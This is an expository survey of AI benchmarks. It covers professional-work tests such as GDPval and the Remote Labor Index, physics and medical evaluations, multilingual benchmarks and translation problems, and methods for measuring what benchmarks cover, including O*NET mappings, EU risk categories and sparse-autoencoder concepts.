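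The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gave a much lower estimate of what AI could do at the time. It uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

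In autumn 2025, the best system matched professionals on nearly half the tasks in GDPval but only one in forty in the Remote Labor Index. The choice of work probably explains most of the gap. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, while a Remote Labor Index project takes nearly 29, and many of the freelance projects also involve 3D models, video or sound. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of a profession AI could take over, but the sixteenfold rise on the index in 13 months shows very fast progress on the same kind of work.

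*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of professional research, calculations in theoretical physics. The team asked experts for calculations whose answers were unpublished, hard to guess and easy to check. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had solved in a paper. One took a calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asked for the result in four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day to work out. The team turned formulas into numbers so that a program could mark the answers.

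The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved. All had tools for writing and running code.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It missed one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. The team first thought Astra had got several others wrong, but the experts checked and found the mistakes in their own solutions. Losing web access made little difference to most agents, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. GLM did better without web access, largely because a sign error in its run with access spread through a set of linked problems.

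Each agent had only one attempt, so Astra's three-problem lead over Opus could be chance. The difference between these two and the other three agents is too large to be chance.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known methods can solve them. A physicist must also decide which questions are worth asking and change direction when one proves too hard. In the team's experience, current agents do both badly, but TheoPhysEval does not measure either.

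*PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems in which a model must derive a published result and another 43 in which it must work out what follows when the theory's conditions change. The benchmark also assesses the model's argument, since faulty reasoning can produce a correct number.

Answers at this level are hard to mark accurately. Chandra and colleagues report higher scores than some other physics benchmarks do, although they judged their own problems to be harder. They suggest that marking errors in the other benchmarks may be part of the reason. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-mark answers and concluded that leading benchmarks were broken and nearly saturated. When models are as good as the people who write the answer key, a low score may be due to mistakes in the key.

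### Whether exam scores predict performance in practice

Bedi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 519 studies that evaluated language models in health care. Only 5% used data from real patient care, while nearly half tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. The review covers studies up to February 2024, before HealthBench and MedHELM were released, so the balance may have improved.

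Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can make use of a model's medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Participants often left out important details and did not always follow the model's correct suggestions. Tests with exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures.

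A study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, suggests that the result depends on who uses the model. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. GPT-4o was also one of the models in the study by Bean and colleagues, and it scored only 32% on HealthBench.

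So the same model helped trained clinicians but was of little use to the public. Exam scores can rule out models that lack the necessary knowledge, but they are a poor guide to whether people will benefit from using a model. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking users for missing details. Testing this would take another trial with real users.

### Fields that still have little or nothing

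Coverage is best where answers are easy to check or the data is already labelled. Within theoretical physics, for example, TheoPhysEval has seven problems in quantum field theory but only two in particle physics, partly because of whom the organisers knew and partly because some areas produce more calculations with a definite answer. Even quantum field theory had no systematic benchmark before QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems, according to the paper that introduced it, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026). The humanities, where scholars often disagree about what a good answer would be, seem to have much less coverage.

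Good legal test data exists for a few jurisdictions. LexGLUE covers US law, EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Chalkidis and colleagues list separate datasets of court cases from countries such as Brazil, Thailand and Turkey, but a lawyer in one of those countries could learn little about a model from its LexGLUE score.

Social media benchmarks still depend heavily on Twitter, now X. Antypas and colleagues adapted a hate speech dataset that also had comments from YouTube and Reddit, but they removed those comments so that their suite would contain only tweets. SoMe draws on 32 platforms, but its data is mostly in English and Chinese.

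GDPval's occupations come from the nine largest sectors of the US economy and consist mainly of computer-based work. Farming, construction and school teaching are therefore missing. Much of a farmer's or builder's work is physical, so a language model could do only part of it. Teaching is a more important omission because students already use these models to learn. GDPval compares finished documents, which would not show whether a student had understood anything.

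## Which languages have benchmarks, and how that is measured

SuperGLUE included only English tasks, and most specialist suites are in English too, with exceptions such as the Chinese medical suite CBLUE. The world has more than 7,000 languages. Since 2020, researchers have extended testing beyond English to some of them, either by building one suite for many languages or by creating a version of GLUE for a single language.

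### One suite for many languages

*XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) has 11 tasks in 19 languages, and some of the tasks require the model to write text. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) covers 40 languages with nine tasks. Both suites mainly test transfer, in which a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model on English examples and then tests it in the other languages.

This design needs labelled training data in only one language, so adding another takes only a test set. That avoids the obstacle SuperGLUE created by requiring public training data. The drawback is that a low score can mean either that the model handles the language poorly in general or that it fails to apply what it learned from the English examples. In 2020, models that matched people on many English tasks did much worse in other languages, especially at analysing grammar and finding matching sentences.

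Much of the content also came from English. Both suites include XNLI, a set of entailment questions in the style of GLUE's MNLI that professionals translated from English. Both also include PAWS-X, a translation of PAWS, the paraphrase test that SuperGLUE left out. *XTREME-R* (2021), a successor with ten tasks and 50 languages, dropped PAWS-X and added a translation of SuperGLUE's COPA, a multilingual version of CheckList, and a leaderboard that breaks down results as ExplainaBoard does.

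Counting the languages in a suite can overstate its coverage, because some tasks include only some of the languages. XTREME has 40 languages, but its entailment test, XNLI, covers 15, so at least 25 have no entailment test.

### Copies of GLUE for single languages

CLUE combined nine Chinese tasks in 2020. RussianSuperGLUE, from the same year, has Russian counterparts to most of SuperGLUE's tasks and a translation of its diagnostic set. KLEJ covers Polish and JGLUE covers Japanese. These suites mostly keep GLUE's short inputs, labelled training data, automatic metrics and public leaderboard.

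GLUE reused existing datasets, which was harder to do in the many languages that had few. IndicGLUE, which covers 11 Indian languages, generates some of its tasks automatically, such as choosing the right headline for a news article. Park, Han and colleagues (2021) built all eight Korean tasks in *KLUE* from scratch, using texts that they could legally share. This takes far more work than collecting existing datasets, but it lets the designers choose tasks that suit the language.

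Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which a test in only Hindi or only English doesn't cover. GLUECoS (2020) has six tasks for Hindi-English and Spanish-English text, including entailment and question answering. LinCE (2020) has four tasks and covers the same two mixtures, plus Nepali with English and Modern Standard Arabic with Egyptian Arabic.

A newer test, *IndicDBBench* (2026), measures how well models turn questions into database queries, and it includes Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a side experiment with four models, accuracy was between 6.1 and 18.6 points lower in five Indian languages than in English. The drop was smaller in Hinglish for three of the four models, perhaps because Hinglish keeps many English words.

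### What translation gets wrong

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to cover many languages, but it can change how hard the questions are. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how grammatical gender can reveal an answer when a program translates a question and its options separately. In Spanish, for example, a blank after "una" needs a feminine noun, so a model could pick the only feminine option without knowing the answer. Other errors make questions harder. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that translation errors were associated with lower accuracy, even after accounting for faults in the original questions and whether models could answer them in English.

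Even a perfect translation keeps the original subject matter. One of the 57 subjects in MMLU, for example, covers moral standards in the US, and a Swahili translation would too. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators whether answering MMLU questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The annotators reviewed 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and judged that 28% required such knowledge. Western culture made up 86.5% of the labels for cultural knowledge, and North America or Europe made up 84.9% of those for geographical knowledge.

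The sample gives every subject equal weight, but MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others, so the share for the whole test may not be 28%.

Singh and colleagues then released Global MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages. Professionals translated or corrected the questions for 14 languages, and the team used machine translation for 16. Volunteers helped with another 11, but a language needed only 50 human-checked questions to qualify for this group, so most of its questions could be unedited machine translations.

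The team ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample and on each part of it. On average, 3.4 models per language changed rank on the questions that needed no cultural knowledge, and 5.7 did on the culturally sensitive ones. This difference is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it seems, because the culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking more closely. The two parts also cover different subjects, since more than half of the culturally sensitive questions are from the humanities and only 3% are from science and technology. Some ranks also changed in English, where the questions had not been translated. The results do show that the choice of questions can change which model ranks higher.

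On the culturally sensitive questions, models generally did better with human translations than with machine translations in French, but in Yoruba, a Nigerian language, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with machine translations. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. If so, such a test could overstate how well a model understands what Yoruba speakers write.

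### Tests written in the language

*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) contrasts Global MMLU, which labels the cultural bias in an existing test, with INCLUDE, which uses questions from local exams. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. The exams range from school history papers to driving tests and medical licensing exams. Native speakers checked the newly extracted questions, and the other 40% came from earlier benchmarks.

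Local exams avoid translation errors and ask about things people in the country are expected to know. But their scores are hard to compare across languages. If a model scores 80% in Italian and 60% in Greek, the Greek exams may simply be harder.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, dealt with this by pairing every question with an English translation. Their benchmark has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, and about 78% of the questions are new. It divides them into four types:

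- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that depend on the country, such as the speed limit.
- Region-anchored questions concern a place but have answers that English reference works record.
- Region-embedded questions need knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments.

The table gives some of the results for the first and last types, with each language counting equally.

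| Model | Region-agnostic, original language (%) | Region-agnostic, English (%) | Region-embedded, original language (%) | Region-embedded, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

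Llama's main problem is language. It scored 16 points higher in English than in the original language on region-agnostic questions, which need no local knowledge. The commercial models did better in the original language, especially on region-embedded questions. They may recall local facts more easily in the language they learned them in.

Faulty translation probably explains some of that advantage. Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English even on region-agnostic questions, where recalling local facts should not matter. GPT-5.5 produced the translations, and people did not check all of them. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into types, agreeing with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

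Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average in the original languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant, so the overall ranking is a better guide than it would seem from the 36 alone. The rankings for Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe differed most from the overall ranking.

Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions that models cannot answer in any language. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if the combined accuracy of the 23 models was no better than chance in both the original language and English. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark, and among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Some of these questions may have wrong official answers. The definition also depends on the mix of models. If all four commercial models got a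 question right in both languages and the 19 open-weight models got it wrong, combined accuracy would be 17%, and the question would count as dark because guessing would give 25%.

### Measuring how well languages are served

Counting the languages that have benchmarks gives Icelandic and Hindi equal weight and does not show whether a language has one test or fifty. Researchers have proposed more informative measures.

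In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the data available for them. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
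| 1, Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers does not determine a language's class. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 69 entries in the catalogues, the other with 18 million native speakers and two entries.

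Researchers still use the classes to judge whether benchmarks underrepresent languages with little data, but the classes measure how much data a language has, not whether it has tests or how well models work in it. The classes are also old, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that they may understate what is available now. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) objects that they do not account for whether web platforms and pretrained models include a language.

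Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured performance instead. Their score for a task combines two quantities for each language *l*. Utility, u_l, is the performance of the technology divided by the best possible performance. Demand, d_l, is the language's share of the total weight, which depends on its number of speakers, n_l, raised to a power τ:

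d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ

M_τ = Σ d_l × u_l

The sums cover all languages. Every speaker counts equally at τ = 1, and every language counts equally at τ = 0.

Suppose there are only two languages, with 90 million and 10 million speakers, and a technology has a utility of 0.9 in the larger one and 0.3 in the smaller. At τ = 1, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. At τ = 0, each language has a weight of one half, so the score is 0.60. At τ = 0.5, the weights are proportional to the square roots of the speaker counts, a ratio of three to one, so the score is 0.75.

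The choice of τ also affects which language to improve first. Raising the smaller language's utility by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score at τ = 1 but 0.05 at τ = 0. When Blasi and colleagues applied this reasoning to real languages, the priorities were Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at τ near 1, languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba at intermediate values, and languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri and North Sami, at low values. Calculation can't settle which τ is right, because that depends on how much one values speakers relative to languages.

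A low score on this measure can also reflect missing tests as well as poor technology. In 2021, the standard entailment benchmark covered only 15 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. Even perfect results in all 15 would have produced a score of about 0.002 at τ = 0, because untested languages count as zero. Adding a test for another language could therefore raise the score even if no model improved.

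*GlobalBench* (2023) adds a measure of equality, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when performance is the same in every language and approaches 1 when only one language has any support. The coefficient has to accompany the utility score, because a technology that worked equally badly in every language would also get 0.

Blasi and colleagues also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations, so researchers had little academic incentive to add languages.

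### What the audits found

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest count in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They used a language model and then manual checks to narrow 370,000 papers to 2,024 that contained labelled datasets from 2021 to 2024. They excluded datasets that were only in English and those for translation or images. English was still the most common language, appearing in nearly 1,000 of the papers, almost half. Chinese, Spanish, French and German followed. The study charts the counts for the top 50 languages but does not give exact shares.

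Wu and colleagues then tested whether benchmark rankings match users' preferences. They ranked 30 models on each benchmark and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the rank correlations for Chinese.

| Benchmark | Source of the Chinese questions | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school maths) | Human translation | 0.86 |
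| ARC (school science) | Machine translation | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exam subjects) | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Machine translation | 0.55 |
| Global MMLU (exam subjects) | Human translation | 0.49 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | Machine translation | 0.47 |
| XNLI (entailment) | Human translation | 0.23 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | Human translation | 0.11 |

The study emphasises that CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, did better than both the human and machine translations of MMLU. But this comparison covers only one language, and the machine-translated ARC did better than CMMLU. What a benchmark tests seems to matter at least as much as whether its questions are translated. The gap between the two MMLU translations was at most 0.03 in each of the five languages tested. Arena users are not typical speakers of their languages, and their votes may depend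 on style as much as on accuracy.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* is a smaller, more recent audit, from October 2026. It covers 51 benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Sub-Saharan Africa has 62 of these languages, Europe 45, South Asia 43 and the Americas 14. Oceania has two, although people there speak more than 1,400 languages.

About 65% of the languages are in Joshi and colleagues' two lowest resource classes. These languages typically have tests for only one to three kinds of task, mainly translation and classification, while the best-served languages have a median of 14. There are very few safety tests in low-resource languages. The audit's headline figure is that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, but the figure in its text is 48 of 219, or 22%.

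Wu and colleagues found that 61% of benchmarks were not translations, while the 2026 audit found that 56% of test material was translated from English. The main reason for the difference is probably that the audit counts each language in a dataset separately. If researchers translate one test into 40 languages and write ten others in one language each, translations make up 9% of the datasets but 80% of the dataset-language pairs. If each dataset is counted once, the audit's figure for translations falls to 35%.

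The audit also looked for signs that models had seen the test questions in training. It compared seven models' performance on the original questions and on paraphrases, since a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. It found signs of memorisation in 68% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X and 45% for MGSM, but in only 1% for INCLUDE and 2% for Global MMLU. Newer tests therefore seem less likely to have been seen in training, but the method depends on good paraphrases, which are harder to produce in languages with little data.

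No multilingual benchmark has become standard. Developers cited INCLUDE, MGSM and the translation test FLORES-200 most often, but each appeared in only four of the 23 model releases the audit examined.

### African and South Asian languages, and dialects

IrokoBench covers 17 African languages with three tasks. AfroBench covers 64 languages with 15 tasks, and *AfriqueLLM* (2026) uses it as the main test for a family of models trained on African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) reports results on a shorter version of AfroBench with 14 languages. Every model did better in English than its average in the African languages, and translating into those languages was especially hard. The best models in that comparison, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, are now old, so INCLUDE-2.0, which has 32 African languages, is a better guide to recent models' factual knowledge.

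The 2026 audit counts IrokoBench among the tests written directly in African languages, but IrokoBench's questions are human translations of English ones. Its maths questions, for example, come from GSM8K. Africa's lead in native tests may therefore be smaller than it appears in the audit.

India has many language model benchmarks but no common one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Sarvam AI, Krutrim AI and BharatGen reported results on largely different suites, which makes their models hard to compare. In July 2026 the Indian government added *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of six benchmarks that includes MMLU in 16 Indian languages and a test of social bias adapted to India. All five open-weight models evaluated on the set refused every harmful request in its multilingual safety test, so that test cannot show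 which of the five is safest.

Other Indian suites show that written answers are hard to mark fairly. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) has 3,471 factual questions about India, in English and 19 other languages. Marking by exact text match gave scores 17 to 25 points lower than marking by a language model. The difference was largest for Indian words with more than one accepted spelling.

Dialects have received less attention than languages. DialectBench (2024) combined existing datasets covering 281 dialects and closely related languages in ten tasks, but few of the suites above distinguish between varieties of a language. Blasi and colleagues compared systems on spoken questions in several varieties of Arabic and Swahili. The systems worked about equally well for the different Arabic vernaculars but better for Modern Standard Arabic. They were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili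 in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya.

Results can also differ between countries that share a language. INCLUDE-2.0 compared local questions in Spanish with their English translations. Asking in Spanish helped more than average for questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for questions about Panama and Uruguay. These differences reflect local knowledge, not necessarily dialect, but a single score for Spanish would hide differences of either kind.

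### More languages or better tests

Researchers disagree about whether to add languages or to improve the tests for those already covered. The argument for adding languages is that most have no test, so nobody can tell whether a model works in them. Singh and colleagues call the 42 languages they cover a tiny fraction of the world's linguistic diversity. Translating existing tests is the quickest way to add more, and using the same questions in each language makes the results easier to compare.

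The 2026 audit argues instead for tests that communities help to design. It finds that the datasets with the most languages rely most on translation and reflect local culture least. A poor test can also do harm by giving developers false confidence, as a machine-translated test in Yoruba might.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) criticises both translated tests and local exams for measuring recall of facts more than use of the language. Its benchmark has models complete goal-directed dialogues in 30 languages. The tasks are generated afresh, so models are less likely to have memorised them.

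Some newer suites combine translated prompts with local content. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests whether models follow simple instructions in 14 Indian languages, using one set of prompts of each kind. The translated set allows comparison between languages, and the local set is a check that the results are not just an effect of translation. IndicQuest's developers plan a similar mix, with 20% of the questions written separately for each region.

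INCLUDE-2.0 covers more than twice as many languages as Global MMLU and takes its questions from local sources, which is evidence that researchers don't have to choose between breadth and validity. But it depends on multiple-choice exams, which exist mainly in languages that schools and governments use. Only about half of the world's languages have a written form, so any test for the others would have to use speech.

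## How researchers measure what benchmarks cover

To find gaps in existing benchmarks, researchers need a list of what benchmarks ought to cover, and their choice of list partly determines which gaps they find. For audits of language coverage, the obvious list is the world's languages. There is no agreed list of abilities, fields or uses, so researchers have made or borrowed several.

Ott and colleagues, who mapped thousands of benchmarks, concluded that benchmarking activity alone cannot show whether the important tasks have tests. In an earlier study they had compared medical datasets with what clinicians wanted to automate. They found nothing at all for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administration. (MedHELM, which also started from a list of clinical jobs, now tests both.)

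Not every omission from a benchmark is a flaw. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) divides the requirements a benchmark doesn't test into evaluation gaps and scope boundaries. SuperGLUE's exclusion of medical notes was a scope boundary because its designers stated it and gave a reason. The same exclusion becomes an evaluation gap when someone uses a SuperGLUE score to choose a model for a hospital.

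### Catalogues made by hand

The 2021 survey lists known benchmark suites and then names apparent gaps. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* is a much larger catalogue of the same type. It sorts 283 benchmarks into general abilities, particular fields, and targets such as safety and agents. Its headings include robustness, psychology and intellectual property, but none is devoted to efficiency.

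Catalogues are useful for finding a test but weak for finding gaps, because their headings come from the benchmarks collected, so a subject that nobody has tested gets no heading. The survey does name two omissions: tests of whether a model's reasoning process is credible, and tests in changing environments. Both may be real, but they rest on the authors' judgement, so another researcher could not recalculate them. Catalogues of this size also contain errors. This one lists XTREME as three datasets, although it has nine tasks.

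### What people use models for

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, based their list of abilities on the work people do with AI. They grouped tasks that an earlier Danish study had rated as much faster with ChatGPT into six abilities. They then checked these groups against data from Anthropic, which had matched more than four million Claude prompts with work tasks. Each of the 100 most common tasks, which together made up just over half of the prompts, needed at least one of the six abilities.

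The table shows the share of use in those 100 tasks that involved each ability. The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can involve several abilities.

| Ability | Share of use (%) | Examples of benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1 | SWE-bench, HumanEval, WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9 | None |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5 | WritingBench, Chatbot Arena's creative writing section |
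| Retrieving information | 16.6 | MMLU, SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6 | MRCR, FACTS Grounding |
| Structuring data | 4.0 | None |

Reviewing work means finding problems in something and suggesting improvements, so a lack of benchmarks for it would be a very large gap. But part of this gap arises because Miller and Tang treated tasks and benchmarks differently. They let a work task count towards several abilities but assigned each benchmark only to the ability it tests most directly. They say that correcting errors in existing software needs both technical assistance and reviewing, yet they count SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, only as technical assistance. Checking the tone of an email, another of their examples, does seem to have no widely used test.

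Coverage of summarising may be worse than it appears in the table, because MRCR requires a model to find planted passages in a long artificial text, which is closer to retrieval than to summarising.

The usage data has its own bias. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of the employees who used AI had non-technical jobs, but nearly two thirds of the high-use Claude prompts concerned technical assistance. They suggest that developers send many prompts in a row, while other workers send fewer and more varied ones. Usage logs also omit tasks that people would ask for if models were better at them.

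### Jobs and skills

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks with O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and the activities they involve, including work that people do not yet give to AI. The researchers took 43 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act in an environment such as a web browser, and had GPT-5 match the tasks with O\*NET's job families and skills. Two people checked a sample of 90 and agreed with about 90% of the matches.

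Most of the benchmark effort went to computing and mathematics, mainly programming, although these fields account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, although at least 70% of the work in each is digital. The benchmarks mostly tested getting information and working with computers, and had little on dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

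The study's overall coverage figures look much better, at 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). A family or skill counts as covered if it has at least one matching example, so law, with roughly 60 examples, counts as much as programming, with thousands. The figures also depend on how much of each benchmark the team had. The Remote Labor Index covered only five of the 23 families, but the study included just nine of its projects.

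*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the same 41 O\*NET activities with 452 benchmark names and found tests for only 24 activities (59%). It used about ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues but found less coverage, probably in part because it assigned whole benchmarks to activities. Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks, so a single unusual task could add a skill. Their 43 benchmarks also included some for physical work and social interaction.

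Even 59% may be too high. The mapping lists 21 benchmarks for "assisting and caring for others". Nine are versions of MMLU, and four are different names for MMMU, an exam with images. Another is WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

### Requirements in regulation

The EU AI Act's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models lists capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as evading human oversight, and propensities, such as a tendency to discriminate. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each of 194,955 benchmark questions by which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tests. On a sample of 597 questions that experts also labelled, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

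More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. No question tested for evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. When the team grouped the categories into the Code's four main risks, harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had 1.7%, cyberattacks 0.8%, and loss of control 0.4%.

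The 88.2% overstates how well benchmarks test manipulation. Only 642 questions concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Nearly all the rest concerned hallucination or bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, which a model may get wrong only because it does not know the answer.

The zeros are also less alarming than they look, because the questions come from only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, which they judged to have little to do with safety. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The 115,700 questions counted for MMLU must include a lot of training material, since its test set has only about 14,000.

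Some of the labels look wrong as well. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It gave no question in the other five benchmarks this label. This seems more likely to be a labelling fault, though Prandi and colleagues treat it as a sign of the exam's forward-looking design. Their expert sample had only 30 questions from the exam, so it could easily have missed the problem.

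*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) drew on a wider range of benchmarks. The researchers matched candidate benchmarks with specific harms, and those harms with the four risks. They assembled 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, with a group of questions for each risk. Public tests therefore exist for all four risks, but the researchers chose the ones with the clearest evidence and did not measure how fully they cover each risk.

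### Concepts found inside a model

People wrote all of these lists, but *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) took its list from a language model, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Using only a few features at a time tends to make each one respond to something recognisable, such as dates or computer code. A language model can then label each feature based on the text that activates it. The study calls these features concepts, and its set for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000.

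To measure coverage, the method adds up how strongly a concept responds to the tokens in a question and divides by the number of tokens, so that long questions do not count for more. It adds these results over all the questions in the benchmark to get a total, A. Then:

coverage of a concept = A for that concept / average A over all concepts

If a concept's total is 6 and the average is 2, its coverage is 3. A concept's score for a set of benchmarks is the average of its scores on each one, so a concept that scores 3 on one benchmark and 0 on nine others gets 0.3. A concept counts as missing if its average is practically zero.

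Bohacek and colleagues applied this to ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, BBQ for social bias, and Natural Questions for facts. A few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. The study found 314 concepts, about 1%, entirely missing, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements".

One of the ten best-covered concepts was "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams", although none of the ten benchmarks tests football. The benchmarks have equal weight, so a single one that contained a lot of sports news could produce this result. For example, a score of 30 on one benchmark and 0 on the others gives an average of 3. Another top concept marks the start of a new conversation. The method therefore measures what the text contains, which can differ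 from what the questions test.

The same problem affects the missing concepts. The formula uses only the text of the questions, but a model's statement that it needs more information appears in its reply. A benchmark could use deliberately incomplete questions to test for such statements and still score zero for the concept.

Most concepts are irrelevant to any particular benchmark. A language model classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. To find important gaps, Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out missing concepts that seemed to belong. Although the list of concepts comes from inside a model, deciding which ones a benchmark should cover still takes judgement, and some of Gemini's choices are debatable. For example, it listed "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages" as missing from LogicBench,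 a test of logical reasoning whose designers may never have meant to include them.

The method did better on SWE-bench, where it found that compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts. This fits the benchmark's contents, because none of its 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

Removing a random fifth of the questions, repeated 100 times, barely changed the scores. Replacing Llama's autoencoder with one for Gemma 2 2B gave similar themes but different individual concepts, so the exact number 314 has little meaning outside this set-up. Both checks test whether the results are stable, and neither shows that benchmarks should have tested the missing concepts.

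A more basic limit is that the method cannot detect concepts the autoencoder lacks, so gaps shared by the training data and the benchmarks are the hardest for it to find. If a model had learned almost nothing about Warlpiri, an Australian language, its autoencoder would probably have no Warlpiri concepts, and the method would not show that Warlpiri was missing from the benchmarks.

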